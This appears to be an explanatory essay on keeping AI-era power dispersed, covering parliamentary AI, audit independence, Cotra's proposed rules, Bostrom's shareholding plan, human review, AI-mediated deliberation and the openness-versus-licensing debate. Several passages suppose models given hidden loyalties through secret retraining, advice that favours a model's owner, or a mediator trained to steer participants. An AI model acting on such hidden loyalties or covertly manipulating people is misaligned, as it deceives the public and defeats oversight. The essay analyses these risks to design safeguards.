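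A defender of rule by a few could reply that variety is also dangerous. If each ruler controlled weapons that could destroy civilisation, and one person in a million was willing to use them, ten rulers would be much safer than a million. Large groups also find it harder to agree, and majorities have enforced cruel moral codes for centuries. A small, curious and tolerant group could ask AI systems to make the best case for every rare belief, and might listen more carefully than a parliament does.

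The danger in that reply comes from giving each person the power to act alone, and voting doesn't give anyone that power. A million people can vote, argue and publish without any of them being able to launch a weapon. Curious rulers might learn a great deal from an AI that argued for unpopular beliefs, but they would choose when to ask it and when to stop, whereas the settlers in Germantown did not have to wait to be asked.

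## What could keep control in many hands?

The Germantown settlers needed only paper and a meeting house to object to slavery, but a parliament or campaign group challenging a government that runs on AI would also need its own AI, and someone inside the state who could still act on what it found. Different safeguards could interrupt events in the imaginary country at different steps.

| Step in the imaginary country | Safeguard | Status in late 2026 |
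|---|---|---|
| 1. Two companies own the best AI | Competition policy and open-weight models | In use, but computing power remains concentrated |
| | Sale of every model a company uses itself | Proposal |
| | Wider share ownership | Possible at listed companies, often with little voting power |
| 2. Ministries can't leave their contracts | Easier switching; trained staff who review decisions | Partly in EU law |
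| 3. Ministers and directors agree on a formula | AI for parliament; public deliberation | Ordinary commercial licences; advice only |
| 4. Judges can't reconstruct decisions | Outside audits; right of appeal | Mostly voluntary; partly in law |
| 5. The police run on the owner's system | AI that puts the law above its owner | Proposal |

### AI for parliaments, courts and opposition parties

A parliament with its own AI could rerun the cabinet's formula with different weights and publish how the winning policy changes. A court could use AI to look for patterns across thousands of appeals. Some legislators can already rent systems like those the ministries use. In September 2025, the US House of Representatives announced that it would offer Microsoft's Copilot to thousands of staff. But a company that rents out a system can raise the price or end the service, and may keep records of what users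 ask. An opposition party that planned its campaign on such a system might reveal its plans to the government's main supplier.

Parliament would be safer if it had a copy of the model in a data centre it controls. The companies in "Licensed Utopia" resist a proposal much like this one. A second copy would be expensive and would give thieves another place to steal the model from. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a group to plan a public computing cluster, though mainly for research.

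Under American broadcasting law, a station that sells airtime to one candidate must give rival candidates the same opportunity. A similar rule for AI companies would stop them from reserving a better model for the governing party, although a rich party could still pay for more use of it.

### Cotra's two rules

Cotra's first rule, that companies must sell any model they use internally, is meant to prevent a secret lead. A rival, a ministry or a newspaper could buy any new model that a company was using to speed up its research.

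Whether the rule worked would depend on its details. A company could set a price nobody else could afford, or run a million copies itself and sell customers time on a hundred. It would also want time for safety tests before release. If its AI doubled in ability every month, a one-month delay would leave customers with a system half as capable as the company's own.

Under the second rule, companies would train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Suppose a chief executive tells such a model to delete records before an inspector arrives. The model refuses because destroying evidence is a crime. Nixon's attorney general similarly refused an order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. To stop the chief executive from secretly retraining the model, several people might have to approve each training run and record it in a log that none of them could edit. Anyone who wanted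 to give the model a hidden loyalty would then need accomplices again.

These controls would slow down ordinary work, and a model that misread the law could refuse lawful orders. It is also unclear whose law a model should follow when its maker sells it in fifty countries with conflicting rules.

Cotra also considered keeping several companies at the same level of ability, but argues that a closer race gives each company less time to make its AI safe, and that nobody can control the gaps between companies precisely.

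### Inspectors who answer to someone else

Inspectors who work inside a company, as METR's did at Anthropic, can examine evidence that outsiders never see. But Anthropic decided how much of it the public could read, and under the White House accord, auditors answer to the board of the company they audit.

Financial auditing has had similar trouble. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and set up a public board to supervise the auditors.

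Two California bills from 2025 proposed something similar for AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in court if those models caused harm. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but certifiers would also have a reason to be lenient, because leniency would attract more customers. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct.

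An audit can also miss a danger because it didn't test for it. A team that tests whether a model helps people make weapons won't necessarily discover that the model gives ministers advice favouring its owner. Inspectors who look for such bias need access to the model itself, which increases the risk that someone steals it.

### Suppliers that customers can leave

Competition policy is most useful before a ministry loses the ability to change suppliers. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move their data elsewhere, and from January 2027 it forbids them to charge for the switch. A ministry could then afford to leave, but it would still need staff who understood the work and another supplier good enough to take over.

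An open-weight model can be that other supplier. Once someone has downloaded it, its maker can't raise the price or switch it off, so a threat like the one in "Silicon Blackmail" is much weaker. Several companies publish such models, though even the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Running a large model takes many chips, and a state that rented them from a big American cloud company would still depend on that company, even though it no longer depended on the AI developer.

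### Would spreading the shares spread the power?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests leaving AGI in private companies and encouraging foreign governments and their citizens to buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government could ban unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. The companies would place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

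Bostrom expects powerful investors to defend the model because they would profit from it. Rival states could buy a share of the first AGI and might then be less willing to race. He also thinks the world already roughly follows this model, so moving closer to it would be easier than creating a new international body.

To compare his plan with an American national project, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. If each had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be

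1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, so ownership in his model is slightly less unequal. But the figure for his plan measures only who owns shares, and votes may be much more concentrated. In his illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If founders held just 0.1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares carried one vote, the founders would control just over half of the votes. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but the basic design doesn't guarantee this.

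Americans without savings would also lose out under Bostrom's plan, because they would have no shares, whereas a national project that stayed democratic would give them a vote. He replies that charities or public funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and that a national project might not stay democratic.

The promise not to nationalise protects investors but weakens the state's strongest means of stopping a company that has become too powerful. In the single-company version, the government would hold back the company's competitors and waive competition law. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

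### A person who can change the decision

If people can demand human review, someone has to stay trained to do the work, which makes it easier for a ministry to leave its contract with an AI supplier. Since 2018, EU data protection law has let people refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, with some exceptions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends.

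In California, a law signed on 30 September 2026 prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Another protects the right of doctors to use their own judgement when AI is used in a patient's care. The first law's effect depends heavily on how courts interpret "only". A manager who approves 200 dismissals an hour isn't really reviewing them. The Dutch officials who handled high-risk benefit applications couldn't see the reasons for the scores. Reviewers need to know the reasons for a decision, and to have enough time to consider it and the power to overturn it.

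Suppose the imaginary country makes ten million benefit decisions a year. If officials spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 1.7 million hours, or roughly 1,000 full-time staff. If they reviewed only the 2% of cases that people appealed, at an hour each, about 120 staff would be enough. The second arrangement costs much less, but 120 people couldn't take over the service if the contract ended.

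Individual appeals miss some changes, such as an increase in the score needed to qualify for a carer. To expose such changes, a ministry would have to publish its thresholds and the number of people each change affects.

### An AI mediator for public debate

Citizens could also help choose a system's goals and weights before it computes anything. Assemblies of ordinary people do this kind of work, but they are expensive and can't be very large. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through free and rational debate.

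1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these rankings to choose the drafts it shows the group.
3. Participants rank the drafts and criticise the winner in private.
4. The system writes revised versions, and participants rank those too.

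In 75 groups, the researchers trained a sixth person to mediate and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human's 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

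Groups also became less divided. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Across the main experiments, the gap between the larger and smaller sides widened by about eight percentage points. Groups did not converge when members only read one another's opinions, but they did converge in a similar way when the human mediator won, so the procedure may matter more than the machine. The machine's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, which would let many more groups take part.

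The mediator's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, the same as the minority's average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. Even so, the majority side gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%. Such a mediator might give more weight to the views of people who lose every vote, but they would still need rights that the majority can't remove.

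The researchers then ran an online assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, ethnicity, income group and region. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't move. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the machine had steered groups towards a position by writing statements that favoured it. However, most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which built the system. They had trained it to find agreement among participants, but an AI owner could train a mediator to move people towards the owner's views instead.

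The machine can't check facts, and the assembly heard no expert witnesses. Online groups lack the gestures and friendships of a meeting in person. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen this human side of democracy. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that there is also little other evidence to compare the results with.

### Engaged California

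California already uses AI in public consultations. Its Engaged California programme, modelled on online consultations in Taiwan, began with residents affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires. More than 900 people took part, according to the Miami Herald's *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, and the process led to 19 recommendations, as Random Lengths News' *Gov. Newsom Launches Engaged California Statewide* (2026) reports.

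Weinberg (2025) writes in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* that the discussions were quick and civil. But he thinks the state needs to recruit a more representative group, and that short written exchanges generally can't settle difficult trade-offs. The state also couldn't pay participants directly, which favours people with free time.

Engaged California's first statewide round, on AI and work, used a questionnaire that ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026 (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). Over 2,700 people shared their views, or about one resident in 14,000 (Engaged California, *What we heard*). The state planned to invite some of them to small online discussions (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*), so it could choose only from people who had volunteered.

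Staff use a language model to look for themes in the comments and help sort them for the final report, according to Government Technology. Few readers would notice if the model left out an unwelcome theme, so it is useful that, after an earlier round with state employees, the state kept a record of its prompts and model versions for auditors to check, as the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI* explains. Bots could also flood a consultation with fake opinions. Another of California's September laws makes clear that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people.

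A law of 19 September 2026 gives Engaged California a legal basis from January 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), the leader of either house of the legislature or the state's secretary of government operations can choose a topic. Outside donors may not help choose topics or join the discussions. The programme must report each year whether the government carried out earlier recommendations and whether they helped.

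The costs look modest. An analysis of an earlier version, California Legislature's *AB 2103*, called them "likely absorbable". But outside an emergency, a consultation starts only if the legislature or another state body funds it, and its recommendations only "inform" policy. In the imaginary country, a cabinet could therefore hold such a consultation every year without changing its formula.

### How much power does the public get?

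*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for distinguishing consultation from real power and applies it to decisions by companies as well as governments.

| Democracy Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the existing authority decides |
| 1 | Advises when the authority asks |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a set procedure |
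| 3 | Writes binding rules |
| 4 | Starts automatically in certain situations, such as before a company deploys a new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Engaged California fits Level 1, as does a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for a research model. The company later used one of the resulting principles to train a model it released.

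A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can commit everyone to a poor decision if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. They suggest judging the quality of the process and the public's trust in it before handing over more power. An organisation can also try a binding process for a limited time, such as two years.

The owner must also be unable to take the power back, which is harder to arrange. In 2009, Facebook promised to obey its users' votes on site rules if at least 30% of them took part. In December 2012, 88% of voters opposed changes that would end the voting system, but fewer than 1% of users had voted, so Facebook abolished the system.

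### What the law leaves out

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring by governments and companies. They may not rate people over time on their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or too harsh. For example, a city could not refuse someone a library card because of a low score for paying bills late. The ban wouldn't stop step 3, because a cabinet that chooses whatever policy scores best is rating policies rather than people. The Act exempts AI that governments use only for defence or national security.

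SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is a small step towards Cotra's first rule. The law covers events such as mass deaths and cyberattacks, so a company that lawfully gained control of most ministries would not have to report it.

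Neither law limits how much of a government one supplier may run. Neither requires a company to sell its internal models or a cabinet to publish its objective function.

### Openness and misuse

Spreading powerful AI widely makes it harder for any one owner to rule, but it also gives the same AI to people who want to build a virus or shut down a hospital. Licensing a few companies makes misuse harder but gives those companies more power, as happens in "Licensed Utopia".

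Supporters of openness can argue that societies usually recover from attacks, whereas nobody can reverse lock-in. Openness also gives defenders the same tools as attackers, and lets independent researchers check models for hidden loyalties. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, a hostile government has to take over only those few.

Supporters of licensing can reply that some attacks are irreversible too. An engineered pandemic could kill millions, and no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Defenders must protect every hospital because an attacker needs to find only one with weak security. A wave of attacks could also make people demand the kind of central control that openness was supposed to prevent.

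Whether access to an AI model should be restricted probably depends on what the model can do. A model that is good at drafting laws would help an opposition party a great deal and a terrorist very little, so there is little reason to restrict it. There is a stronger case for restricting a model that can give advice on making viruses, because that would help a terrorist much more than an opposition party.

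Governments can also guard against biological weapons at a later step, when someone orders the materials. Another of California's September laws requires companies that make genetic material to verify their customers and check what they are sending. Someone with a dangerous recipe would still have to get past a supplier, so the state could tolerate more open models at the same risk. However, buyers may find suppliers outside California, and these checks don't prevent cyberattacks, which require no laboratory materials.

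A developer could instead give new models to defenders first and to everybody else later. Suppose hospitals and power companies need six months to repair the weaknesses a model finds. If AI doubles in ability every year, the newest models would be about 1.4 times as capable as the public's by the end of the delay, which is a tolerable gap. If ability doubles every month, they would be 64 times as capable, and the delay itself would create the kind of lead that Cotra fears.

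A government could also combine licensing with wide access by licensing a few developers on condition that they sell on equal terms to any buyer who passes a security check, including their competitors. Bostrom's single-company version instead has one developer and many shareholders, but owning a share doesn't give anyone the use of the model.

If a government runs the security checks that decide who may buy powerful AI, it could reject an opposition party as a security risk, so rejected buyers would need a court that could overrule it. The judges would have to weigh secret evidence about what the model can do, and they could hardly rely on the government's own AI to explain it.
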